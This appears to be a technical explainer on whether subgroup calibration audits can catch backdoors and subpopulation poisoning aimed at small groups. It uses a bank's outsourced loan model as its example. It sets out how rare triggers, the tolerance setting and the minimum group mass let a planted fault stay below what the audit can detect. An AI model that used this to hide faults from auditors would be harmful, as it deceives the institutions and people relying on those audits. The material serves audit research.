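# Can subgroup calibration audits detect backdoors aimed at narrow populations?

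## What a subgroup calibration audit measures, and the faults it is asked to find

Many organisations run models that somebody else trained. A bank may buy one that estimates how likely each loan applicant is to default, and a hospital may buy one that estimates a patient's risk of a disease. The buyer can check such a model against past cases whose outcomes it knows. In a subgroup calibration audit, a thorough form of this check, the auditor tests whether the predicted probabilities match the actual outcome rates overall, then searches very many overlapping groups of people for one where they do not match.

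Computer scientists devised the audit to find unfair predictions, which sabotage can cause. Anyone who trains a model or supplies its data can plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the model's output on inputs they choose. A backdoor may harm or favour only a small group of people and leave everyone else's results unchanged. The audit searches through small groups, so at first sight it should find such a backdoor.

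Suppose a bank hires an outside company to train a model that predicts loan defaults. The company delivers the finished model, and the bank holds 10,000 labelled records that the company never saw. Each record contains a past borrower's application form and a note of whether the borrower defaulted.

### Calibration overall and inside a group

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in their survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, define a predictor as a function $p$ that maps each input $x$ to a number between 0 and 1. Here $x$ is a completed application form and $p(x)$ is the model's probability that the applicant will default. Write $y = 1$ for a borrower who defaults and $y = 0$ for one who repays. The predictor is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $v$ that it gives out,

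$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid p(x) = v] = v.$$

In words, of the borrowers to whom the model gives 30%, 30% default. Real models only come close to this.

Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. A model that gave every applicant the average default rate would be perfectly calibrated, as Gopalan and Hu point out, and it would be useless for choosing between applicants. Calibration is also an average over the whole population, so a small group can go badly wrong inside it. Suppose the bank's model gives out only two scores, 10% and 30%, and the bank's records look like this:

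| Borrowers | Given 10% | Of these, defaulted | Given 30% | Of these, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 5,000 | 500 (10%) | 5,000 | 1,500 (30%) |
| 100 market traders | 0 | – | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| 100 night-shift workers | 50 | 15 (30%) | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| The other 9,800 | 4,950 | 485 (9.8%) | 4,850 | 1,485 (30.6%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated across all the records, but it overstates the risk for market traders threefold. There are so few traders that this error hardly changes the figures for anyone else, and a bank that looked only at the top row would miss it. For the night-shift workers, the average prediction is 20% and 20 of the 100 defaulted, so the model is right on average, but it swaps the predictions for the safe and risky borrowers.

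Two definitions separate these cases. Multiaccuracy requires the average prediction to match the average outcome in every group on the auditor's list. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, write it as a condition on every test $c$ in a class $\mathcal{C}$, with a tolerance $\alpha$:

$$\mathbb{E}[c(x)\,(p(x) - y)] \le \alpha.$$

For a simple group, $c(x)$ is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The class also contains the negative of each test, so it covers predictions that are too low as well as too high. The predictions for the market traders violate multiaccuracy if the tolerance is tight enough, but those for the night-shift workers do not violate it at all.

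Multicalibration is stricter. It requires calibration to hold inside each group $S$, score by score:

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[y \mid p(x) = v,\ x \in S] - v\,\bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } S \text{ in } \mathcal{C} \text{ and every score } v.$$

Both small groups in the table violate this. Papers differ in how much slack they allow for small groups and rare scores, and some allow partial membership in a group. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026), for example, uses "group weights" where the formula above uses plain membership.

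The list of groups, $\mathcal{C}$, is the group class. Each group in it needs a rule computable from the input, such as "market trader, under 30, renting, no previous loan". If the form has twenty yes-or-no questions, the rules that fix the answers to exactly four of them already define 77,520 groups, most of them overlapping with many others. The auditor cannot include every conceivable group. Kim and colleagues note that to satisfy multiaccuracy on all possible tests, a model would have to reproduce the outcomes exactly, and no small sample contains enough information for that. The choice of class therefore determines in advance which people the audit can protect.

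### How the auditor searches

A subgroup calibration audit uses labelled samples to search a group class for violations of multiaccuracy or multicalibration. An auditor can check a short list of groups one by one. For longer lists, Kim and colleagues use a learning algorithm to do the search. The auditor first computes the residual $p(x) - y$ for each record. A borrower scored at 30% has a residual of +0.3 if they repaid and −0.7 if they defaulted. The algorithm then looks for a rule, computable from the form alone, that takes high values where the residuals are high. Of the 100 market traders, 90 contribute +0.3 and 10 contribute −0.7, for an average of +0.2, so a rule that singles out market traders would fit this description. If the algorithm finds a rule whose average product with the residual exceeds $\alpha$, the model fails the audit, and the rule describes the people on whom the model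 fails. Kim and colleagues ran this search with ordinary tools, ridge regression and decision trees.

The multiaccuracy formula multiplies a group's average error by the group's mass. The mass of a set of inputs is the probability that one random draw from the audit distribution lands in it, and the audit distribution is the distribution from which the auditor draws labelled records. Market traders have a mass of 1% in the bank's records and an average error of 0.2, so they contribute 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002. An auditor who had set the tolerance at 0.01 would pass the model despite its threefold error on market traders.

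The bank's audit distribution consists of its past borrowers. It leaves out applicants the bank turned down, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid. The auditor has some choice over the distribution. Kim and colleagues suggest that it may be "aspirational", with a larger share of people from historically disadvantaged groups than the real population has. Their accuracy guarantee for a group improves as the group's share of the distribution grows.

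### Three planted faults

If the outside company is dishonest, or someone tampered with its data, the bank could face any of three different faults.

A subpopulation attack makes a model err on ordinary inputs from a chosen group. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term for an attacker who can only add records to the training data. The attacker picks a filter function, a rule that determines who belongs to the target group, and adds records that pass the filter but carry a false label. In the bank's case, these would be realistic records of market traders, falsely marked as having defaulted. Jagielski and colleagues measure target damage, the rise in the error rate inside the group, and collateral damage, the rise outside it. The attacker wants high target damage, low collateral damage and few added records. Once the model is in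 use, the attacker doesn't need to do anything more, because a market trader who fills in the form honestly gets a bad score.

Such an attack might produce the market traders' row in the table. A trainer who carelessly included too few market traders in the data could produce the same row, and an auditor could not tell from the figures which had happened.

A group-conditioned trigger is a feature of the form, or a small change to it, that switches the fault on only when the applicant belongs to the target group. Suppose the trigger is a requested amount that ends in 37. A market trader who asks for 8,000 gets a fair score, but one who asks for 8,037 gets a terrible one. The trigger does not change a nurse's score. A loan broker who fills in forms for clients and knows the trigger could then have market traders refused at will. *Anchoring Bias* (Luo and Shu, 2026) defines this kind of fault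 for models that take both images and text, and measures the gap in accuracy between the target group and everyone else. The attacker wants that gap close to zero on clean inputs and as wide as possible on triggered ones. In the paper's definition, the attacker also aims to evade standard performance audits.

The remaining fault is a backdoor that works on any input, regardless of group. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) also uses a bank as its example. The bank outsources its loan classifier to a firm called Snoogle, which returns an accurate classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, Snoogle can take any customer's form $x$ and compute a slightly different form $x'$, perhaps with the last digits of the loan amount changed, on which the classifier reverses its decision. Snoogle could then sell a "profile-cleaning" service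 to people who want a loan they would not otherwise get. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently tell such a classifier from one trained without a backdoor.

A backdoor of this sort can still serve a narrow population if Snoogle sells only to certain customers, such as one family or one town. That restriction appears nowhere in the model, and the information on an ordinary application form may not be enough to identify those customers.

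Security researchers generally reserve the word "backdoor" for faults with a trigger. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), follows that usage in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and classifies subpopulation attacks separately, as targeted poisoning. For the bank, the label matters less than the result, because in every case somebody has planted a fault that harms or favours people they chose.

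NIST considers poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs control over the training process. The cases it documents are Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and an incident at the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, none of which targeted a demographic group. But a company that trains a model for a client has that control from the start, and NIST calls the design of models that withstand supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem".

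### What the auditor gets to see

The three faults affect very different shares of the bank's records. The subpopulation attack affects all market traders, who make up 1% of the records. If one loan amount in a hundred happens to end in 37, the group-conditioned trigger affects 1% of those traders' records, or about one record in the whole file. The key holder's backdoor affects practically none, since Goldwasser and colleagues observe that the inputs that activate an undetectable backdoor must have vanishing density in the data. These small shares don't limit the harm once the bank starts using the model, because a broker who knows the trigger can enter a loan amount ending in 37 on every form.

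If the records hold few activated inputs, or none, the auditor may want to go beyond the records. An auditor with black-box access can submit any input to the model and read the output. An auditor with white-box access also sees the model's weights and code. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, divide access more finely. They imagine a medical board that is auditing a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with outcomes attached, and has to work out whether these are the real outcomes or ones that someone generated at random from the program's own probabilities. If the board cannot tell, the program's probabilities are as good as the truth for any purpose within the board's powers. Dwork and colleagues then vary what the board may see:

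- the files and outcomes alone;
- the program's prediction for each of those files as well;
- the program's answers to any query, including queries about patients who are not in the files;
- the program's code.

The board can enforce something equivalent to multiaccuracy with files and outcomes alone, and multicalibration if it also has the predictions. An audit for multicalibration therefore needs less than black-box access, because predictions on the sampled records are enough. Dwork and colleagues nonetheless argue that where courts use risk scores, the auditor should at the very least be able to query the program freely.

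If the bank could query the model freely, it could invent a market trader who asks for 8,037 and see what the model predicts. It could not use that prediction to check calibration, because calibration compares predictions with outcomes, and an invented applicant never repays or defaults. The bank could still notice that 8,037 and 8,036 get very different scores, but only if it thought to try both amounts.

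### A shared origin

The audit was designed with sabotage in mind from the start. *Multicalibration* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) introduced the notion as one that "aims to mitigate inadvertent or malicious discrimination" that enters at training time. Its preprint, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), distinguishes discrimination that comes from biased data from discrimination that comes from the analysis of the data, and concentrates on the analysis. The bank's audit is limited in the same way, because it takes the bank's own labels as the truth and so will not show whether they are biased. The paper on multiaccuracy by Kim and colleagues explicitly allows for a classifier that an adversary has chosen so as to err on a protected group while appearing fair by cruder measures, which is the situation a subpopulation attack creates.

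Michael P. Kim also co-wrote the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors with three others. He did his doctorate under Reingold and then worked with Shafi Goldwasser at Berkeley. In a talk announced on the page of Princeton University's *CITP Seminar* (2023), he discussed both multicalibration and undetectable backdoors, and described the backdoors as a serious obstacle to trust in machine learning. Another co-author, Or Zamir, writes in *Finding Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning* that a trainer can bias a model on purpose and leave the bias "completely undetectable".

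Work on multicalibration and work on undetectable backdoors both borrow an idea from cryptography, that two things are effectively identical if no efficient test can tell them apart. Multicalibration compares real outcomes with the outcomes that the model's probabilities would generate, while the definition of an undetectable backdoor compares the tampered model with an honest one. A model could pass either comparison and fail the other, so the definitions alone do not determine which of the three faults the bank's audit can reveal: the subpopulation attack, the group-conditioned trigger or the key holder's backdoor.

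## Theory: which planted faults change the audit's numbers

Whether a planted fault shows up in the bank's audit depends mainly on how much of the audit distribution it affects. The formal definition of multicalibration makes this precise, but it also includes some deliberate slack that a planter could use.

### The slack in the definition

Write $p^*(x)$ for the true probability that an applicant with form $x$ defaults. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, call a predictor $p$ $\alpha$-calibrated on a group $S$ if some subset $S'$, containing at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the group, satisfies

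$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[p^*(x) \mid p(x)=v,\ x\in S'] - v\,\bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every score } v.$$

The predictor is $\alpha$-multicalibrated on the class $\mathcal{C}$ if it is $\alpha$-calibrated on every group in $\mathcal{C}$. The tolerance $\alpha$ both caps the error at each score and sets the fraction of each group that the auditor may leave out. The theorems also require a minimum group mass $\gamma$, the smallest share of the population that any group in $\mathcal{C}$ can make up.

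The auditor leaves out people whose scores are too rare in the group to judge calibration. The auditor sorts the scores into bands of width $\lambda$ and skips any band that holds less than a share $\alpha\lambda$ of the group. With $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ both at 0.1, there are ten bands. The auditor skips any band that holds less than 1% of the group, so the skipped bands together hold less than 10%.

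A model could give out many different scores, each to so few people that the error at any one score is negligible as a share of the whole population. The paper describes this as an attack on approximate calibration and blocks it by measuring the error at each score relative to the number of people who receive that score.

The exemption still leaves room for a planter, because at $\alpha = 0.1$ a model can satisfy the definition on market traders and treat a tenth of them in any way. The loan-amount trigger (a request that ends in 37) touches about 1% of the traders' records, a tenth of what the exemption allows. A subpopulation attack on market traders doesn't fit within the exemption, because it touches all of them. The auditor could add "market traders whose requested amount ends in 37" to the class, and the full rule would then apply to that group. But the auditor would have to think of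 the group, and its mass is only 0.0001, or one person in the bank's 10,000 records.

### The audit-and-correct loop

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibrated predictors exist by building one, and each round of the construction is an audit. The simpler version, for multiaccuracy, runs as follows:

1. Start with a prediction of 0.5 for everybody, or with an existing model.
2. For each group in the class, estimate the average outcome from the records and compare it with the average prediction.
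3. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, shift every member's prediction by the gap, keeping it between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat until a full pass through the class finds nothing to correct.

In the bank's table, correcting the market traders means lowering 100 predictions by 0.2. This cuts the model's total squared error against the truth by 100 × 0.2², or 4, whatever the individual traders' true probabilities are. In a population of $N$ people, each correction provably cuts this error by at least $\tfrac{3}{16}\alpha^2\gamma N$. The error starts at no more than $N$, so the loop stops after at most $16/(3\alpha^2\gamma)$ corrections.

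For multicalibration, the loop corrects one score band inside one group at a time. The bands depend on the current predictions, so each correction changes which sets of people the loop will check next. If it keeps using the same records, it gradually fits chance patterns in them. Using fresh records for every correction would solve this but would require about $\log|\mathcal{C}|/(\alpha^6\gamma^6)$ records.

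The authors found something cheaper. The loop submits its current guess for a band, and a mechanism that holds the records replies with a tick if the guess is close enough and with a slightly noisy estimate if it isn't. The noise makes the replies differentially private, meaning that no single record noticeably affects them, and known theorems then guarantee that the replies also hold for people outside the sample. With this mechanism the loop needs

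$$O\!\left(\frac{\log|\mathcal{C}|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}\right)$$

records.

An auditor who only wants to test the company's model, not correct it, runs the comparison step once. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, describe a general form of the loop that suits this use. The auditor looks for a suspicious rule in one part of the records and measures its violation on another part, which protects against rules that only fit noise. Ye and Li also divide the violation by the rule's root-mean-square size. For a group of mass $\mu$ with average error $e$, this changes the violation from $\mu e$ to $\sqrt{\mu}\,e$, so the market traders' violation rises from 0.002 to 0.02. This scale gives small groups more weight, though still less than large groups with the same average error.

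### How far the 2026 papers moved the sample bound

Recent papers mostly use a different yardstick, the total calibration error of a group. It adds up the errors at all the scores, weighting each by the share of the whole population that it affects:

$$\mathrm{Err}_S(p) = \sum_v \Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{x\in S,\ p(x)=v\}\,(v-y)\bigr]\Bigr|.$$

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that a learner needs about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ records, up to logarithmic factors, to push this below $\varepsilon$ in every group at once, as long as the number of groups grows no faster than a power of $1/\varepsilon$. By the same measure, the 2017 algorithm needs about $\varepsilon^{-7}$ records, based on its formula with $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ both set to $\varepsilon$.

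The new rate is also a lower bound. The proof uses about $m = 1/\varepsilon$ kinds of applicant whose true default rates rise in slightly irregular steps, and a small family of groups chosen so that any multicalibrated predictor has to get the steps right. Estimating one rate to within $1/m$ takes about $m^2$ records, and there are $m$ rates, so the total is about $m^3$. If the number of groups stays fixed while $\varepsilon$ shrinks, $\varepsilon^{-2}$ records are enough, because the learner can split the population into every combination of groups and estimate each rate directly.

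The algorithm behind the $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rate assigned scores partly at random, so two identical applicants could get different scores, which is awkward for a bank. In June 2026 Noarov and Roth removed the randomness without worsening the rate. Their predictor needs about $1/\varepsilon^3 + \log|\mathcal{C}|/\varepsilon^2$ records, where $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of groups, so the number of groups has little effect unless its logarithm is close to $1/\varepsilon$ or larger.

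*Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) studies a weaker guarantee, in which the model is calibrated over the whole population but only right on average in each group. It takes about $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ samples if scores may be random and slightly more if they may not. This saves data, but a test of the weaker guarantee misses some backdoors. The night-shift workers in the bank's table, whose safe and risky members have each other's scores, would pass it, because swapping predictions within a group doesn't change the group's average. The planter can then adjust scores outside the group to keep the whole population calibrated.

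To apply these formulas to the bank, suppose it wants a relative tolerance $\alpha$ of 0.1 in every group of mass at least 0.5%. Its class contains 63 million groups, so $L$, the natural logarithm of that number, is about 18. On the newer yardstick, an error of 0.1 in a group of mass 0.005 counts as $\varepsilon = 0.0005$. The figures below omit constants and hidden logarithmic factors, so only their rough size is meaningful.

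| Guarantee | Formula | Records for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy (2017) | $L/(\alpha^2\gamma)$ | 360,000 |
| Multicalibration (2017) | $L/(\alpha^{11/2}\gamma^{3/2})$ | 16 billion |
| Multicalibration, fixed scores (June 2026) | $1/\varepsilon^3 + L/\varepsilon^2$ | 8 billion |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed scores (November 2026) | $L^{1/3}/\varepsilon^{8/3} + L/\varepsilon^2$ | 1.7 billion |
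| Calibrated multiaccuracy, random scores (November 2026) | $1/\varepsilon^{5/2} + L/\varepsilon^2$ | 250 million |

The exponent fell from seven to three, but the number of samples the bank needs for full multicalibration only halves. The 2017 formula treats the tolerance and the group mass separately, and its sample requirement grows fairly slowly as groups shrink. The 2026 formulas combine both into $\varepsilon$, which raises the requirement when the groups are tiny and the tolerance is moderate, as is usually the case when looking for a fault aimed at a narrow population.

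These figures are all for training a model that passes, but the bank already has a model and wants to know its error. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) shows that about $(d+m)/\varepsilon^2$ records are enough to estimate the error to within $\varepsilon$. Here $m$ is the number of different scores and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class of groups is, which is at most 26 for 63 million groups. With ten scores and the same $\varepsilon$ as before, that comes to roughly 140 million records. Okoroafor also proves that in the worst case every method needs at least about $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^2$ records. The running time of the search is a separate obstacle.

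### Measuring the distance to a multicalibrated model

A tiny change in a model's scores can greatly increase its total calibration error. Suppose a model gives every applicant a score of 50%, half of them default, and the information on their forms shows which half. The model is perfectly calibrated. If we raise the scores of those who will repay to 50.1% and lower the others to 49.9%, the error rises from zero to about a half, because everyone with the same score now has the same outcome.

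For this reason theorists also measure distance to calibration, the average amount the predictions would have to change for the model to be perfectly calibrated. Gopalan and Hu point out that if every prediction moves by at most $\varepsilon$, this distance also changes by at most $\varepsilon$. In *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026) show that the simplest version of this idea doesn't work for many groups at once, using a counterexample with only three kinds of borrower.

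Suppose kinds A, B and C are equally common and default at rates of 80%, 20% and 80%. The auditor's class contains two groups, A with B and B with C. A model that gives everyone 50% is calibrated on both groups, so its distance to multicalibration is zero. If C's true rate rises to 80.001%, a shared score for A and B must still be 50%, but a shared score for B and C must be 50.0005%, and B can't have both. The only predictor calibrated on both groups is then the truth itself, which differs from the model's scores by 0.3 on average. The model's distance jumps from zero to 0.3 because of a change that no sample of fixed size can rule out.

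Derhake and colleagues found a version that avoids this defect by also requiring calibration on every intersection of groups. In the example, B would then count as a group of its own, and the model would score 0.3 whatever C's exact rate was. But this version can require too many records to check, because $k$ groups can cut the population into as many as $2^k$ pieces. For example, a population might have 100 independent, evenly split yes-or-no attributes, and a model might give everyone a 50% chance of default. Either the model is right about everybody, or half of all the combinations always default and the other half never do. The two cases look the same until some combination appears twice in the records. By the reasoning behind the birthday paradox, this takes on the order of $2^{50}$ records, about a million billion.

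The number of records needed grows only polynomially when there are few pieces and each holds a reasonable share of the population. This is usually the case for practitioners who audit a handful of named groups. But according to *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026), nobody can estimate the true distance to calibration to better than a quadratic factor, even for the population as a whole. An estimate of 0.01 may therefore be compatible with a true distance near 0.1.

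Another result from Derhake and colleagues may matter more to someone who suspects tampering. They construct a model that is within $\varepsilon$ of calibration on each of two groups but would have to change by a large fixed amount before its worst-group error fell below $\varepsilon/2$. A small error in every group is therefore weak evidence that a model is close to an untampered one.

### Why rare faults barely register

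Suppose the company changes the output of an honest predictor $p$ on a set $A$ of inputs with mass $\mu$, producing a new predictor $p'$. How much can the total calibration error of a group $S$ change?

Inputs outside $A$ contribute exactly what they did before. An input inside $A$ leaves one score and joins another, so it can disturb the sums for at most two scores. Since $v$ and $y$ both lie between 0 and 1, it disturbs each sum by at most its own mass. Adding over all scores gives

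$$\bigl|\mathrm{Err}_S(p') - \mathrm{Err}_S(p)\bigr| \;\le\; \sum_v \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\mathbf{1}\{x\in A\cap S\}\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{p'(x)=v\}+\mathbf{1}\{p(x)=v\}\bigr)|v-y|\Bigr] \;\le\; 2\mu.$$

This bound is derived from the definition and is not a quoted theorem. It holds for every group, including one that consists of exactly the altered inputs, so a richer group class doesn't weaken it. For multiaccuracy the bound is tighter, at $\mu$ times the largest shift in any prediction. The earlier jump from zero to a half doesn't contradict the bound, because the tiny shift in that example applied to every input, so $\mu$ was 1.

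The distance measures are also insensitive to faults on small sets. Changing the predictions on a set of mass $\mu$ moves the predictor by at most $\mu$ on average, so its distance to any fixed set of predictors changes by at most $\mu$. This applies to distance to multicalibration with or without the intersections. Derhake and colleagues write in a footnote that a group of exponentially small mass would not show up in any sample of reasonable size, and they weight each group's error by its mass so that such a group can't dominate the total.

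If the auditor divides by the group's mass, as the 2017 definition does, the relative error can be very large inside a group made up only of altered inputs. But the auditor has to estimate that error from $n$ random records, and the chance that they include even one altered input is at most $n\mu$. If they include none, the inputs, outcomes and predictions in the auditor's file are exactly those that the honest model would have produced. Every statistic computed from the file is then also the same, whether or not it relates to calibration. The tampering can therefore raise the chance of an alarm by at most $n\mu$.

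The argument applies only to auditors who work from randomly sampled records, not to those who can submit invented forms to the model or read its weights. A small $\mu$ guarantees that the audit's numbers hardly move, but a large $\mu$ doesn't guarantee that an auditor will notice, because the affected people may not form a group in the class, or the errors may cancel within that group.

### The bank's search in numbers

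Suppose the bank's form has 100 yes-or-no questions. The company trains an accurate model, then raises the predicted default risk by 0.3 for everyone who gives a particular combination of answers to four of the questions. This is a subpopulation attack with no trigger. The combination matches 0.5% of borrowers, as it would if about 27% of people gave each of the four answers, independently of the others.

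If the auditor suspects this group from the start, the test is simple. Average the residuals (prediction minus outcome) of the group's members and see whether the result differs from zero by more than chance would explain. Let the auditor accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detection, and let the outcome have a variance of 0.25. The standard formula for the number of members required is

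$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{0.3^2} \approx 22.$$

At 0.5% of the population, 22 members correspond to about 4,400 records.

An auditor with no suspicion has to search. Four questions out of 100 can be chosen in 3,921,225 ways, and each choice allows 16 patterns of answers, which makes 62,739,600 groups. With so many tests at the 5% level, about three million groups would look guilty by luck. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% among all the tests. The threshold rises from 1.96 standard deviations to 6.15, and the formula becomes

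$$\frac{(6.15+0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{0.3^2} \approx 136.$$

That means about 27,000 records. Searching 63 million groups takes only six times as much data as testing one.

The bank, however, has 10,000 records, which would contain about 50 members of the target group. It would detect the fault 99% of the time if it tested that group alone, but only about 3% of the time if it searched the whole class. A tip-off from a customer who noticed that people like her were always refused would therefore help a great deal.

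These figures are idealised. They use a variance of 0.25, the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome, and fewer records are needed at realistic default rates. But the normal approximation behind the formula is unreliable six standard deviations out, particularly when defaults are rare. The correction is also too strict, since the groups overlap heavily, but even if the 63 million groups amounted to only 63,000 separate tests, the auditor would still need 93 members, or about 19,000 records.

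The 27,000 records are far fewer than the 140 million that Okoroafor's formula gave, partly because the formula has to cover groups of every size, and a large group's total varies randomly far more than a small one's. The formula also gives enough records to estimate the error to within 0.1 in a group of this size, whereas the test here only has to detect an error of 0.3.

The company could add a trigger, so that the shift of 0.3 applies only when a member of the target group also submits a form with a feature that occurs once in a million records. The mass of activated inputs would then drop from 0.005 to 0.000000005. The next table compares the two faults in a file of 27,200 records.

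| | Fault on the whole group | Fault that also needs the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on affected inputs | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Mass of affected inputs, $\mu$ | 0.005 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Multiaccuracy violation, $0.3\mu$ | 0.0015 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| The same on Ye and Li's scale, $0.3\sqrt{\mu}$ | 0.021 | 0.00002 |
| Most that total calibration error can move, $2\mu$ | 0.01 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Affected records to expect in the file | 136 | 0.0001 |

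The chance that the file contains any activated record is about 1 in 7,000. The bank would need 200 million records to expect one activated record, and 4.4 billion to expect the 22 that the simplest test requires. It would also have to know the trigger to pick out those 22.

As with the market traders, an audit with a multiaccuracy tolerance of 0.01 would miss even the fault without a trigger, no matter how many records are on file. If the auditor measures relative error instead, but sets the minimum mass $\gamma$ at 1%, the target group is too small to be in the class of groups the audit checks. Anyone who knows these two settings in advance can design a fault that stays below them.

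### Applicants who differ from past borrowers

A theorem in *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) might seem to solve this problem. Future applicants never look exactly like past borrowers, and statisticians have long corrected for such differences by propensity scoring. They estimate how much more common each kind of person is in the new population than in the old data, then reweight the data accordingly, and they must repeat this for each new population. The theorem shows that a multicalibrated predictor can do about as well as propensity scoring even when the new population isn't known in advance, so a guarantee that protects subgroups in one population carries over to others.

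If it carries over to other populations, perhaps it carries over to the population of people whose forms contain the trigger. A simplified version of the argument shows where this fails. Let $w(x)$ be the factor by which form $x$ is more common in the new population than in the audit distribution. If people with the same form default at the same rate in both, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[p(x)-y] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{audit}}[w(x)\,(p(x)-y)].$$

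The right-hand side is a multiaccuracy violation with $w$ as the test. Dividing $w$ by its largest value $W$ gives an ordinary test with values between 0 and 1. If the auditor's class contains that test and the model satisfies multiaccuracy with tolerance $\alpha$, the average error in the new population is at most $\alpha W$.

This is useful for ordinary changes. Suppose the bank opens a branch in a town where market traders make up 5% of applicants instead of 1%, so $W$ is 5. The model in the bank's original table was right on average among past borrowers, but in the new town it would overstate the default rate by about 0.8 percentage points, because it overstates the traders' risk and there are more of them. A model with a multiaccuracy tolerance of 0.0001 would be off by at most 0.05 points. Even if a branch served only the 0.5% target group, $W$ would be 200, and the same tolerance would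 limit the average error to 2 points.

Next, suppose the new population consists of forms submitted by a dishonest broker, all with the trigger. They come from a set of mass $\mu$ in the audit distribution, so $w$ is about $1/\mu$ on activated inputs and zero everywhere else. The bound becomes $\alpha/\mu$. With a tolerance of 0.0001 and the trigger from the last example, the theorem guarantees an average error of at most 20,000, which rules nothing out because no prediction can be off by more than 1. The bound is informative only when $\alpha$ is below $\mu$, and an auditor would need billions of records to verify a tolerance that tight.

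The reweighting factor must also be something the auditor's tests can express, at least approximately. Ye and Li, who extend the theorem under weaker assumptions, stress that its effectiveness depends on how well the loop's learned functions can represent these factors. A class built from four yes-or-no answers can't single out requests that end in 37. The planter can go further and choose a trigger that honest applicants never produce, such as an amount with three decimal places. Then $\mu$ is zero, no finite reweighting of past borrowers yields the broker's forms, and the audit puts no limit on how the model scores them.

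## Theory: the computing cost of searching for the affected group

The bank needed about 27,000 records to search 63 million groups for a shift of 0.3. The search also takes computing time, which can grow far faster than the number of records needed as the class of groups gets richer.

### Why one file of records serves many groups

The auditor can reuse one file of records for all the groups, because each record counts toward every group the borrower belongs to. The Bonferroni threshold rises with the number of groups, but chance results above it become rare so quickly that the number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of $d$ yes-or-no attributes that define $2^d$ groups. About $d/\varepsilon^2$ records are enough to estimate a rate in all of them to within $\varepsilon$.

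Computing time, by contrast, grows in proportion to the number of groups if the program checks them one at a time. The multicalibration algorithm in Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* has this running time. For the bank's 63 million groups and 27,000 records, that means about 1.7 trillion membership checks, which would take about half an hour at a billion checks a second.

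Rules could instead use any number of the form's 100 questions. For each question, a rule can require a yes, require a no, or ignore the answer, so there are $3^{100}$ rules, about 5 × 10⁴⁷. The formula that gave 27,000 records now gives about 136,000, five times as many. A computer testing a trillion rules a second would need about 10²⁸ years to test them all.

The auditor can sometimes shorten this search, because if a group is too small to test, so is every narrower group inside it. On a form with independent, evenly split answers, no rule with more than seven conditions matches at least 0.5% of borrowers. That leaves about two trillion rules, which a large computing cluster could check. But if 95% of people answer no to each question, a rule that requires fifty particular noes still matches 8% of borrowers, and there are 10²⁹ such rules. Theorists turned to an older problem to find out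 whether a better shortcut always exists.

### Auditing as learning from noisy labels

In weak agnostic learning, each record carries a label between −1 and +1, and each group corresponds to a rule $c(x)$ that equals +1 for members and −1 for non-members. The correlation between a rule and the labels is the average of their product. If some rule in the class has a correlation above $\rho$ with the labels, a weak agnostic learner must return a rule $h$, from inside or outside the class, whose correlation is above a smaller number $\tau$. The learner is "agnostic" because nobody assumes that any rule fits the labels well, and "weak" because $h$ may be much worse than the best rule.

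Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that such a learner can replace the group-by-group search:

1. Take everyone whose score falls in one band, say 25% to 35%, and shift the band if it is wrong on average.
2. Label each of these people with half their residual, $(p(x)-y)/2$, and label everyone else 0.
3. Run the learner on these labels, then again with all the signs reversed.
4. If it returns a rule $h$, lower the scores in the band where $h$ is positive, raise them where it is negative, and start again.

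Because scores in the band are right on average, if they are too high for one group, they must be too low for the rest of the band. The group's rule is +1 on the group and −1 on the rest of the band, so it correlates with the labels. As in the original loop, each correction reduces the squared error, which limits the number of rounds.

An auditor who only wants a verdict can stop after the third step and check $h$ on fresh records, as in Ye and Li's version of the loop. This check protects the company from an unreliable learner, but it can't protect the bank from a learner that misses a rule. Although the learner is called weak, the theorem requires it to detect correlations as small as 0.0000025 when the tolerance and band width are both 0.1 and the minimum group mass is 0.5%.

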